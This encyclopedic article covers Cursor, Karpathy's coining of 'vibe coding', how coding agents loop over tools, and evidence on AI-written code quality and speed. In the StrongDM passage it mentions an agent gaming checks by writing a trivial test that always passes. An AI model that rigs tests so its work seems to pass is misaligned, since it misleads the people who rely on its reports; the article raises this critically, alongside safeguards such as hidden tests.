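# Anysphere's Cursor and the rise of vibe coding

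## What Karpathy described and how Cursor made it possible

Vibe coding is a way of building software in which a person tells an AI system what a program should do, tries out the result and never reads the code. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, named the practice on 2 February 2025 in a post on the social network X. He cited Cursor, a code editor from the San Francisco start-up Anysphere, as a tool good enough to make it possible. Later that year, a dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year, and in August 2026 SpaceX paid $60 billion for Anysphere. Professional programmers still disagree about whether anyone should build software this way, and for what purposes.

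### The post

Karpathy described vibe coding in fewer than 200 words, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied onto his blog four days later. He wrote that he talked to Cursor through a dictation program and barely touched the keyboard. He asked for things he could easily have done himself, such as to "decrease the padding on the sidebar by half", because he was too lazy to look for the right line. (Padding is the blank space between the edge of a box on the screen and its contents.) He always clicked "Accept All" and no longer read the diffs, which show line by line what a change adds to and removes from the code. He pasted error messages back in with no comment, which usually fixed the problem. When that failed, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it disappeared.

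Karpathy admitted that the code outgrew what he could follow without reading it carefully. He recommended the method only faintly, as "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", and didn't think it really counted as coding. He also urged people to "embrace exponentials" without explaining the phrase. He seems to have expected models to improve fast enough that messy code wouldn't matter much.

Karpathy is an expert programmer who could have read the code but chose not to. The idea of programming in plain language was not new to him. O'Toole (2025), in *Word*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites the post alongside Karpathy's January 2023 remark that the hottest new programming language was English. The 2025 post added the idea of forgetting that the code existed.

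### From text editor to coding agent

A program's code is text, and even a modest web application spreads it over dozens of files that refer to one another. Programmers work on these files in an editor, which colours the text to make it easier to read, flags obvious mistakes and can run the program. Anysphere made Cursor by building language models into Visual Studio Code, a free editor from Microsoft whose code others may copy and change.

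Early versions of Cursor could finish a line as the programmer typed it, or write code in answer to a question in a chat panel. Composer, the feature in Karpathy's post, took one typed request and proposed edits to every file the request affected. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, dates Composer's arrival to mid-2024. Anysphere called it an "experimental multi-file editing feature" in Cursor's *Changelog*, and users had to switch it on in the settings.

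In *Multi-file edits*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one early user of Composer asked what its buttons meant, including "Accept all", "Reject all" and one for viewing the diff. Another had no idea what to use the feature for. Further down the thread, a user demonstrated one use by asking for a small website on the theme of cartoons and clouds, leaving the choice of fun functions to Composer. The user clicked "Accept All" and had a working page. This was essentially what Karpathy would call vibe coding in his post more than six months later.

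Two more changes turned Composer into the tool he described. On 23 July 2024 Anysphere made Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the default for all users, according to Cursor's *Copilot++ Chunked Streaming (beta), Composer improvements* (2024). The "Sonnet" in Karpathy's post is a model from the same family. On 24 November Composer gained an agent. This early version could choose which files to consult and use the terminal, where programmers type commands, according to Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024).

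Cursor's agent was still optional when Karpathy wrote his post. It became the default seventeen days later, in the 19 February 2025 release described in Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025).

### One request, step by step

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can search a project's files, edit them, run commands and react to the results. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text. According to Cursor's help page *What are coding agents?*, tools carry out the searches and edits, while a "harness", the surrounding software, gives the model instructions and turns its output into action.

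Take Karpathy's sidebar, with made-up numbers. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's reply names a tool, in this case a search of the project for the word "sidebar". The harness runs the search and returns the results to the model as more text. Two files turn up, and the next reply asks to open the one that controls the page's appearance. One line in that file sets the sidebar's padding to 24 pixels. The model's next reply is an edit, which the harness makes in the file and the editor displays as a diff:

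```
- padding: 24px;
+ padding: 12px;
```

The minus sign marks the line that was removed and the plus sign marks the line that was added. Next the agent runs the program or any automatic tests the project has. Suppose the edit also deleted a closing bracket, and the page no longer loads. The error message goes back to the model along with everything that came before it, the model's next reply restores the bracket, and the harness runs the program again. The loop ends when the model replies without calling another tool and reports that the work is finished. Cursor's tutorial *Agents* takes a request for a dark-mode switch through much the same sequence and summarizes the design as "tools in a loop".

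At this point a careful programmer reads the diff, but a vibe coder doesn't. Skipping a two-line diff saves a few seconds. But an agent that builds a login page may change hundreds of lines in a dozen files, and reading them can easily become the slowest part of the job, so people are tempted to skip it.

A vibe coder can miss a change's side effects. Suppose a user asks for less padding in the sidebar, and that padding comes from a setting the page's header and menus share. Halving the setting does what the user asked but also squeezes the header and menus. No error message appears, because the code is still valid. Anyone who reads the diff can see that the edit changed a shared setting, but someone who looks only at the sidebar will be satisfied. The cramped header will show up on the screen sooner or later, but a mistake in who can open the customer database may not.

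Karpathy did part of the loop by hand, copying error messages from the running program into Composer, but Anysphere was already automating this step. Cursor 0.44 came out after the agent was introduced but before it became the default. According to the release notes, the agent could now tell whether a command had failed, and it read warnings from a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes) and fixed the problems they identified. The same release added "Yolo Mode", which let the agent run terminal commands without asking first. In February 2025 the agent still stopped after 25 tool calls and waited for the user to press "continue". Cursor's later documentation sets no limit, and by then the agent could also use a browser to test web pages and take screenshots.

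Cursor also moved the review step. In the first Composer, suggestions took effect only after the user accepted them. In later versions, as Cursor's *Agent mode* explains, the agent's edits take effect as it works, and they stay in unless the user reviews the diff afterwards and rejects them. Cursor reduced this risk with a planning mode, in which the user approves an approach before any editing starts, and with checkpoints. These are snapshots of the files that let a user undo everything the agent has done since a given message, though they help only if the user notices a problem.

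Cursor made vibe coding easy, but Anysphere advised against the central habit of vibe coding, which is not reading the code. The company's tutorial compares agents to fast junior developers who forget things and need oversight. It warns that agents can repeat the same failing approach or make changes nobody intended, and it leaves the user responsible for checking the code.

### Two things called Composer

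Cursor dropped the name "Composer" from its menus soon after Karpathy made it famous. The February 2025 release replaced the Chat and Composer tabs with a single menu that had the agent as its default, according to Cursor's *V0.46 Available Now on Mac & Windows!*. In October 2025 Anysphere reused the name for its own language model, which Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) presented as a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. "Composer" therefore means a feature that edits files with whichever model the user picks in sources from before that October, and usually one of Anysphere's own models in later sources. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Anysphere built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

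Cursor has also varied between users and over time. Its output depends partly on the underlying model, and users could choose among models from several companies. Anysphere also kept rewriting the harness, so a result from early 2025 may not hold for later versions.

### From start-up to Grok Build

Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded Anysphere in 2022, and Cursor came out the following year. Its revenue passed a yearly rate of $100 million in January 2025, the month before Karpathy's post, so he was describing a tool that many programmers already paid for. The rate reached $500 million that June and $3 billion by May 2026. (A yearly rate projects current sales over twelve months, so it is not the same as money already earned.)

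In April 2026 Anysphere announced a partnership with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed Musk's AI firm xAI two months earlier. The agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Anysphere. On 16 June SpaceX told US securities regulators that it would do so, at a valuation of $60 billion and entirely in shares, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026). The sale closed on 14 August. Cursor said in its announcement that it was drawn by SpaceX's computing power, which could train stronger models and run them more cheaply. In July, before the sale closed, SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5, which it said it had trained alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

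On 30 November 2026, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", a name xAI had given in May to its own coding agent, which Bloomberg covered in *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The harness that had made Cursor popular survived the change (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

Cursor nearly lost one of its main suppliers because of the sale. Two weeks after the closing, OpenAI said it would stop providing its models to Cursor on 12 November, citing earlier contract disputes with Musk's companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended access past the deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build, with stronger protections around how SpaceX may use them and their output. Developers could have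 connected their own paid OpenAI accounts even after a cutoff. But the episode showed how exposed Cursor was, because it sold access to models from companies that also sold competing coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

### How the phrase spread and widened

The term "vibe coding" spread faster than Cursor did. On 27 February 2025, less than four weeks after the post, the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose wrote about "vibecoding" several small tools, including a website that checked whether furniture would fit in his car and an app that suggested a school lunch from the contents of his fridge. Roose cannot write code, and in the passage that O'Toole quotes, he uses the word to describe how AI lets "even nontechnical hobbyists" build working apps by typing requests. Karpathy had described an expert who chooses not to look at the code, while Roose was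 describing people for whom looking would be no use. The emphasis had moved from a way of working to a kind of person, although both uses fit the strict sense of the phrase because both kinds of user judge a program only by running it.

Merriam-Webster listed "vibe coding" as trending slang in March 2025, and Collins made it Word of the Year that November. By then many people were using the term loosely, for almost any code that an AI had written, whether or not a person had read it. In March 2025 the start-up investor Y Combinator said that AI had generated 95% of the code at a quarter of the companies in its latest intake. That counts as vibe coding in the loose sense, but the figure doesn't show how much of the code the founders read. Karpathy has since called supervised, professional work of this kind "agentic engineering", but people still use "vibe coding" for both.

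Two cases from 2026 show how broadly the term is used. In January Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that he had basically vibe-coded a visualisation tool for a hobby project, in a programming language he didn't know well. That is close to what Karpathy had in mind. In May some users of rsync, a long-established program for copying and backing up files, found that their incremental backups failed after an update. They saw that dozens of recent changes listed both its developer Andrew Tridgell and Anthropic's Claude, and one of them posted a complaint that used "vibe" as a verb for ruining software. Tridgell replied that he had used AI to add tests and strengthen the program's defences. The complaint rested on Claude's name in the list of changes, which doesn't show whether Tridgell had read the diffs.

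## The main views and where they part

The rsync users wanted to know whether a person had read the code that Claude wrote, and many programmers would have asked the same. Others think the question is out of date and would judge a program by how it behaves, regardless of who or what wrote it. A growing group of professionals takes a middle position, letting agents write nearly everything but still expecting a person to be responsible for the result.

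### People need not read the code

One argument for leaving code unread is that people who can't read code can use it to make tools that usually wouldn't exist otherwise. Besides the lunch app and the furniture checker, Kevin Roose made a tool that summarizes long podcasts and another that makes his social media bookmarks searchable. He called such programs "software for one", a phrase quoted in *What Kevin Roose Missed About Vibecoding*. No company would build a website just to tell him what fits in his car. In The New York Times' *Think A.I. Is Overrated?*, Roose wrote that an idea and a little patience are usually enough.

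Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought Roose had been far too easily impressed. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, he pointed to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that already turned a photo of a fridge into recipes. The models had presumably trained on code like that, so in Marcus's view Roose had seen a copy of old work and no sign that AI could build anything new. Marcus also argued that the last 20% of a program is much harder than the first 80%. If a recipe calls for more eggs than the fridge holds, for example, someone who has never written code has little idea how to fix the program, and keeping it working for years is harder still.

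But someone who wants help with lunch doesn't need an original app, and the charge of copying is less convincing now. In *Meet the new Cursor* (2026), Cursor's founders Truell and Asif wrote that agents now produced most of the company's code, and Cursor is much more complex than a tutorial exercise. The point about debugging is harder to answer. Agents can fix many of their own mistakes, but only if a test, an error message or a person reveals that something is wrong. Marcus accepted that this might not matter in a lunch app, but he worried about software such as an automatic email writer, where errors could do real harm.

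Experienced programmers make a different argument for not reading code, that reading it never guaranteed understanding. A tired reviewer can scroll through 400 changed lines and miss the one that matters. Large systems became too big for any one person to understand long before language models arrived. Even a sceptic such as the Austrian programmer Armin Ronacher grants this, and in *The Coming Loop* (2026) he compares engineers who work on big distributed systems to doctors, who observe symptoms, order tests and try remedies. Programmers also depend every day on code from other teams that they have never read.

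On this argument, developers should put the effort they spend reading code into automated tests instead. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the right answer. If a shop offers a 10% discount, a test can put $100 of goods in a basket, apply the discount and check that the total is $90. An agent can write hundreds of such tests and run them after every change, which no human reader could match. A magazine article that Willison (2026) linked to makes the same point, saying that programming is different because developers can check what an agent makes up by having it run the code.

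StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has an AI team that builds software without looking at the code. The team started in July 2025 with a rule against writing software by hand. It traces its confidence to late 2024, when it found that agents on long tasks had begun to build on their successes instead of piling up errors, and it gave Cursor's "Yolo Mode" as one example. But an agent that writes both the program and the tests can cheat by writing a test that amounts to "check that true is true", which passes whatever the program does. Willison wrote in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that how to prove that unread code works might be the most consequential question in software development.

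A team can make cheating harder by keeping some tests where the coding agent cannot see or change them, or by having a second agent try to break what the first one built. Tests that nobody thought to write are a harder problem. A commenter on Marcus's article described a function that calculates profit margins and could use either of two similarly named totals. If it uses the wrong one, every test still passes, and nobody notices until someone adds up a couple of hundred invoices by hand. Advocates of testing can fairly reply that a person reading the code might miss this too, unless they knew the billing rules. But that person would at least see that there were two totals to choose from.

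As an example of what agents can do, SpaceX says a small team used them to rewrite Cursor's own agent interface in weeks instead of months. This is a seller's account of its own product's speed, and it doesn't show how much of the code the team read or how easy the code will be to change in two years. Truell and Asif wrote in the same 2026 announcement that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents". The Cursor engineer Eric Zakariasson goes further than most. According to the conference organizer AI Engineer, he looks at the results before deciding how much code to inspect. On a scale from 0 (the tool completes a programmer's code) to 5 (a "software factory" in which agents build, test and ship), he puts his own work mostly at 4.

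### Someone must understand the code

Simon Willison worried early on that the popularity of vibe coding would give people the wrong idea about professional work with AI. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) set himself the rule that he wouldn't add any code to a serious project unless he could explain it to somebody else. Even if an AI had written the code, he considered it ordinary software development as long as a person had reviewed it, tested it thoroughly and could explain how it worked.

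His reason is that code has to work, and other people also have to be able to understand it and develop it further. A failing test shows that a change broke something, but someone who understands the system can often tell beforehand where a change belongs and what else depends on it, and may also see that the feature shouldn't be added at all.

Ronacher describes how code can get worse even though every change looks sensible. Models tend to guard against a failure only at the point where it occurs. Suppose a shop's invoice page crashes because one customer's record has no email address. An agent adds a line that skips blank addresses on that page, then adds similar lines when the newsletter and the refunds page fail for the same reason. Each patch works and the program seems sturdier, but the code gets harder to follow. It would have been better to stop the shop from saving a customer without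 an email address. Ronacher finds that models rarely make that kind of repair unprompted, and that the patches accumulate faster when agents run unsupervised for long stretches.

*The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, 2026) makes a related point about teams. A programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions, and sometimes both discovered they had forgotten why it worked. Now one person can have an agent add a login system while another adds caching (keeping copies of data for quick access) and a third rebuilds the database, and none of them has to talk to the others. The team can keep building long after it has lost its shared understanding, because nothing fails right away.

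In May 2026 Ronacher and Mario Zechner, who made Pi, the harness inside the popular AI agent OpenClaw, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* of "vibe slop", bad code that results when people prompt an AI instead of designing and testing a system. Both use AI themselves for drudge work. Zechner told Mims (2026), in *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, that software had already become much buggier and that companies could continue this way for months or even years before suffering the consequences. He expects many small start-ups that depend on vibe coding to fail.

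Zechner's example was Claude Code, which Anthropic builds with heavy use of its own AI. He called it one of the most broken programs he had ever used, citing a flickering screen, too many features and very high memory use. Catherine Wu, who leads the product at Anthropic, replied that the screen flickered because the team was moving fast and putting new features first, and that Anthropic had largely fixed it. She added that the median user had gone from using it 20 minutes a day to 20 hours a week within a year. Neither argument really settles whether relying on AI makes software worse, because people wrote flickering software by hand for decades and will put up with a lot of bugs in a tool they find useful.

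Ronacher tried the opposite approach in September. He asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a variant of the Python programming language and let it organize the work itself. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) reports that he switched it off after 35 hours, 79 sets of changes and a net gain of 75,000 lines. The run cost about $1,200 at list prices and produced nothing of value. The code was full of unexplained numbers, and ordinary parts of the program had begun to rely on a function meant mainly for tests. He admits that giving an agent such a task in one prompt was stupid. This was one unsupervised run, so it is better evidence of how such a project can fail than of how often such projects fail.

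One objection is that code only has to be readable if people are going to maintain it. If agents will make every later change, perhaps it only has to suit agents. Ronacher wonders whether code that looks terrible to him might be perfectly good for a project that no human touches. His answer is that the owners would then depend completely on the machines. They could lose access to the best models through trade restrictions or rising prices, and have nobody left who could repair the software. Cursor's near loss of OpenAI's models makes losing access more plausible.

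He objects to unattended agents only when they write code that is meant to last, and even there he expects them to prevail, although he resents it. He has used them to translate one of his own programs into another language, where the original serves as a check on the copy. He also likes them for speed experiments and searches for security holes, because the code can be thrown away afterwards.

### Agents write and professionals answer for the result

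Karpathy now uses AI for much more than "throwaway weekend projects". In October 2025 he still doubted that agents were ready for serious work, and he spoke of a "decade of agents" rather than a year. He thought they crossed a threshold of coherence two months later (The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). Around then his own work went from 80% human-written code to 80% AI-generated, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift.

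On 4 February 2026 Karpathy looked back at his original vibe coding post, in a text that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reprints in full. When he wrote the post, he said, models were so limited that vibe coding mostly suited fun projects, demos and explorations. Professionals now routinely programmed through agents, but "with more oversight and scrutiny", and they wanted the speed without giving up any quality. He suggested calling this "agentic engineering". He chose "agentic" because 99% of the time people no longer wrote the code directly but directed agents instead, and "engineering" to stress that the work takes expertise, which people can learn and get better at.

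Others had been looking for a new name too. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, complained in 2025 that "vibe coding" misled people into thinking engineers just accepted whatever the AI proposed. He found a day of programming with AI mentally exhausting. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison had tried to keep the word "vibe" in a name for the harder, more disciplined way of working, before he settled on Karpathy's new term.

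Karpathy returned to the distinction at a 2026 event held by the investment firm Sequoia. He said vibe coding raises the floor because it lets anyone build something, while agentic engineering raises the ceiling for professionals. According to the notes in jc-aiwiki's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, he ended by arguing that human understanding is the bottleneck that agents cannot remove. But Analytics Drift also reports that he said he couldn't remember when he last corrected an agent's output. It isn't clear what oversight means if the overseer never corrects anything. Perhaps most of it now happens before any code exists, when a person decides what to build and how to tell whether it works.

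Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, took a similar position at a conference in December 2025. *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he compared vibe coding to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing anything about the wiring. He said this was fine for a quick mock-up of a game or website, but if people kept adding floors to a building with "shaky foundations", things would start to crumble. The distinction suited Truell's business, since he was presenting Cursor as the tool for experts who do want to see the details. It also matches what AI companies told Mims about their own practice. Rohan Varma, who leads the team behind OpenAI's Codex, said Codex can now test websites and look for security problems in its own code, but human engineers remain responsible for reviewing AI-written code in critical systems. Wu likewise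 said that "the human still has the end responsibility" at Anthropic.

The best objection comes from Willison, who practises agentic engineering himself. In May 2026 he noticed that he had stopped reviewing every line his agents wrote, even for production software, which real users depend on. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he compares this to using an image-resizing service built by another team in a large company. He would read the documentation, start using the service, and look at its code only if something went wrong. Unlike that team, however, Claude Code has no reputation to protect. Each time unread code turns out to be right, he becomes a little more likely to trust it when it's wrong, which safety researchers call the normalization of deviance. Taken far enough, this would leave professionals answering for their code in much the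 same way as vibe coders do.

Willison's partial defence is that 25 years of experience help him choose which code to leave unread. He knows that an agent will get a routine database query right. He has become wary of tidy documentation and thorough tests, because an agent can produce both in half an hour. He would rather know that somebody has used the program every day for two weeks. But two weeks of use won't expose a fault that only an attacker would look for.

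### A private tool and a shop

There is little disagreement over Roose's lunch app. Willison is happy for anyone to vibe code a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner. Ronacher's patches hardly matter either, because the owner can throw the app away and ask for another. In 2025, Willison still warned beginners about a few risks. Some people have run up bills of thousands of dollars because their program kept calling a paid service that had no spending limit. A personal tool can also leak passwords or private files. He recommended starting in a sandbox, a closed-off space where a program can't contact other sites, and warned that Cursor had far fewer such protections.

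A customer of a small online shop might change the order number in the browser's address bar from 1041 to 1042 and see a stranger's home address. The owner, who has only opened her own test orders, would think the shop works perfectly. Vibe coding in the strict sense would not protect her from this flaw, and Willison calls it "grossly irresponsible" to build software for other people that way.

A team that relies on testing would have a program log in as one customer, request another customer's order and confirm that the shop denies access. This is a good test, and the team can rerun it after every change. But someone has to think of it, or an agent told to attack the shop has to find the hole. Someone who insists on understanding the code would want to know where the shop checks who owns an order. A central check protects new pages automatically, but if each page has its own, whoever adds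 a page has to remember to include one.

An agentic engineer would probably do some of both. She would let the agent write the check and the tests, but she would read that part closely and barely glance at the code for the shop's colours. If the data leaked anyway, she would have to explain why. In practice this is fairly close to Willison's older rule, since both put someone who understands security in charge, but they differ over how much that person has to read. An owner who can't program has neither option, and might do better to buy a finished shop. Willison quotes the political writer Matthew Yglesias, who decided after five months that he would rather have professional companies use AI to make better and cheaper software and sell it to him.

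### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether code that no one reads stays sound as it grows. Ronacher expects patches to accumulate until people can no longer follow the system and have to rely on agents to diagnose it. StrongDM's team is relying on good enough tests to catch the damage as it occurs.

The other dispute is over whether people can do without programming skill, and whether they can keep it while agents write the code. Marcus feared that enthusiasm like Roose's would discourage children from learning to program. Willison hoped that vibe coding would draw beginners in, but he also says agents amplify the experience someone already has. If he's right about agents, professionals who are responsible for an agent's work need enough experience of their own, and it's unclear how the next generation would get it if they have agents write their code from their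 first day at work.

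## Whether the code holds up

Most research on these questions covers AI-assisted coding in general. The data rarely show whether a person read the code, so the results are only indirect evidence about vibe coding. Many of the results also come from older tools. The best-known speed trial and the largest study of Cursor projects date from 2024 and 2025, when users typically had Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Experiments on how well agents' code accommodates later changes used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Chinese models, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Benchmark scores are the main evidence so far for the models of late 2026.

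### Speed

In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting big jobs into pieces of an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, which mostly meant Cursor Pro. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster.

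The margin of error was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been slight. The programmers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time is more striking, and it's a good reason to be wary of such estimates. But these were experts working on established projects they already knew, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who starts from nothing and doesn't read the code.

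METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no change. METR called the data an unreliable signal.

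The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some programmers refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put some off too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out a job like that removes a 90% time saving from the results. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

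METR therefore thinks AI probably sped programmers up by more than it measured. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits that view. TFD estimates the speedup at 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted large savings, which they tended to withhold from the experiment.

METR studies programmers' speed because it affects how fast AI research can go, a question its later work addresses more directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help. The estimate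 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also measures how fast one company's models improve, not how long a programmer takes to finish a task.

### Warnings and complexity

Teams that work fast can leave messy code behind. Hao He and colleagues looked for this problem in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a settings file that gives Cursor instructions about the project. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that showed no sign of adopting Cursor, used the same main programming language and had been similarly active over the previous six months.

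The researchers compare changes in the two groups. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a project has 100 warnings before it adopts Cursor and 150 a few months later, while similar projects without Cursor go from 100 to 115. The first project would probably have reached 115 anyway, so they attribute only the roughly 30% rise from 115 to 150 to Cursor. This works only if both groups would have changed in similar ways without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but the researchers found no significant difference in trend before adoption.

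In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added roughly three to five times as much code as expected. The gain was gone after two months. Static analysis warnings, which are possible faults that a program finds by reading code without running it, rose by 30% on average. Code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow based on its branches and nesting, rose by 42%. Both stayed up for the six months tracked.

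Much of this comes from the projects getting bigger. A program with 30% more code tends to have about 30% more warnings, even if the new code is as good as the old. Once the researchers accounted for size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings. But it still made the code about 9% more complex, which is better evidence that the agents wrote needlessly complicated code.

One tempting explanation for the lost speed is technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save work now and make later changes costlier. He and colleagues estimated how much complexity slows a project down, and their figures allow a rough check. Adopting Cursor multiplies the lines a project adds by about 2.84, other things being equal. If complexity then grows by a factor of *k*, it multiplies the next month's output by *k* to the power of −0.718. For the two effects to cancel out,

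```
2.84 × k^(−0.718) = 1,   so k ≈ 4.3
```

Complexity would have to rise more than fourfold to cancel the gain in output. It rose by a factor of 1.42, which would cut output by about 22% and still leave it at more than twice the old level. These figures use the paper's published coefficient, which implies that doubling complexity cuts output by 39% if both quantities are on a logarithmic scale, as the paper's other results are. The paper's text instead gives a cut of 64.5% and a break-even point of about threefold. The actual rise was well below both break-even points, so technical debt alone doesn't explain why the gain vanished.

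The researchers suspect that many people tried Cursor, got frustrated and used it less. The output gain persisted in months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings. Warnings and complexity also rose more in those months, so heavier use seems to have increased both. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, in which case the study understates Cursor's effect relative to using no AI. Volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like, while a company might keep its staff on it for longer and have other people check the results.

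### Building on what agents wrote

Complexity scores were meant to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. If agents make all the later changes, as some defenders of unread code expect, the scores may matter less than whether the next agent can make its changes. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method they call CodeThread.

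They took 1,377 tasks from four collections of real programming problems. For each task, they deleted the contents of some functions, the named blocks of code that each do a particular job, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the project's existing tests. This left them with two versions that behaved alike on those tests, one with the original human code and one with the agent's. They then had an agent solve the same further problem starting from each version, and tested the results. Because the first agent's code was checked only by running tests, the study is closer to vibe coding than most.

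Agents did worse when building on agent code than on human code in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models on four collections of tasks. The biggest drop was for GLM 4.7 on a set of larger, professional tasks, where it solved 45.2% when building on human code and 32.0% when building on agent code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 46.3% to 38.6% on the same set. Of the four exceptions, one was a tie, two were small gains for GPT-5, and one was a 6.2-point gain for Claude on a set of only 16 shared tasks, equal to one extra task solved.

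The usual measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The best clues were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which recalls Ronacher's complaint about agents that guard against a failure only where it occurs. But the projects are public, so the human code may have been easier for the models to work with because it was in their training data. The experiment also covers only one change on top of another, while a real project goes through hundreds. Losses might build up over that many changes, or a later agent might repair some of the damage.

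Evidence from working projects looks better for the agents. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares 508 files written by Copilot, Claude, Devin and Cursor with 508 written by people in the same 100 popular projects. The agents had written their files by July 2025, and the researchers tracked every file for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the human ones, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 181 bug fixes, compared with 284 for the human ones.

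Files can go unchanged for reasons other than quality. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may have left the agents' code alone because it was hard to understand, or because some of it was hardly used. People may also have given agents the easier jobs. CodeThread avoids this last problem by having the agent and the human write the same functions, so it is better evidence about the code itself. Sawada and colleagues do show that AI-written files don't necessarily cause a rush of repairs in established projects. But people made 83% of the later changes to those files, so they still had to work with the code.

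*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared how Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, performed on clean and messy versions of six programs. The two versions of each program behaved the same, and the agent attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It succeeded about equally often on both. On the clean versions, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

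Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the checking software they used to define "clean". The company presumably wanted to find that clean code makes agents succeed more often, so its finding of no such effect is easier to believe. He et al. counted their warnings with software from the same company. A rise in those warnings may therefore cost an agent's owner a little money without stopping the agent from finishing a job. But each of the 660 runs in the SonarSource study started from a fresh copy of the program, so no agent had to work on messy code it had written in an earlier run.

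### What a maintainer would accept

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes to accept, and they can reject code that passes every test. Their reviews are therefore a useful check on the argument that tests can replace reading the code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

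The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were only wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had adopted years before, and METR adjusted its results for this inconsistency. The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults.

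Newer models still have trouble with this standard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that grades whether a change is good enough for a maintainer to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise it earns points for correctness and design. The instructions leave some requirements unstated. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

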